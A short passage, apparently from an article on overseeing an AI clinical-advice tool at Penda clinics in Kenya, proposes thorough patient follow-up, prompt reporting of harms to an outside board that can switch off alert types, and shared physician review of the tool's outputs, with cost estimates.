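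Penda's routine follow-up calls would not be enough, because most patients don't answer them, and those in hospital may be among the least likely to answer. The trial's staff kept calling and lost track of fewer than 1% of patients. Following up 1,000 patients this thoroughly would be more informative than reaching a larger number who happen to answer.

An outside board should receive a report within 48 hours of any hospitalisation or death in which the advice may have played a part, as in the trial. It should also have the authority to switch off a type of alert while it investigates.

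The reviews would be the main expense. At 15 minutes each, 400 reviews a month would take physicians about 100 hours. Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers and clinics will take on such work unless regulators require it. But clinics that use the same model and instructions can share the reviews, and 400 a month across Penda's 16 clinics comes to 25 per clinic.
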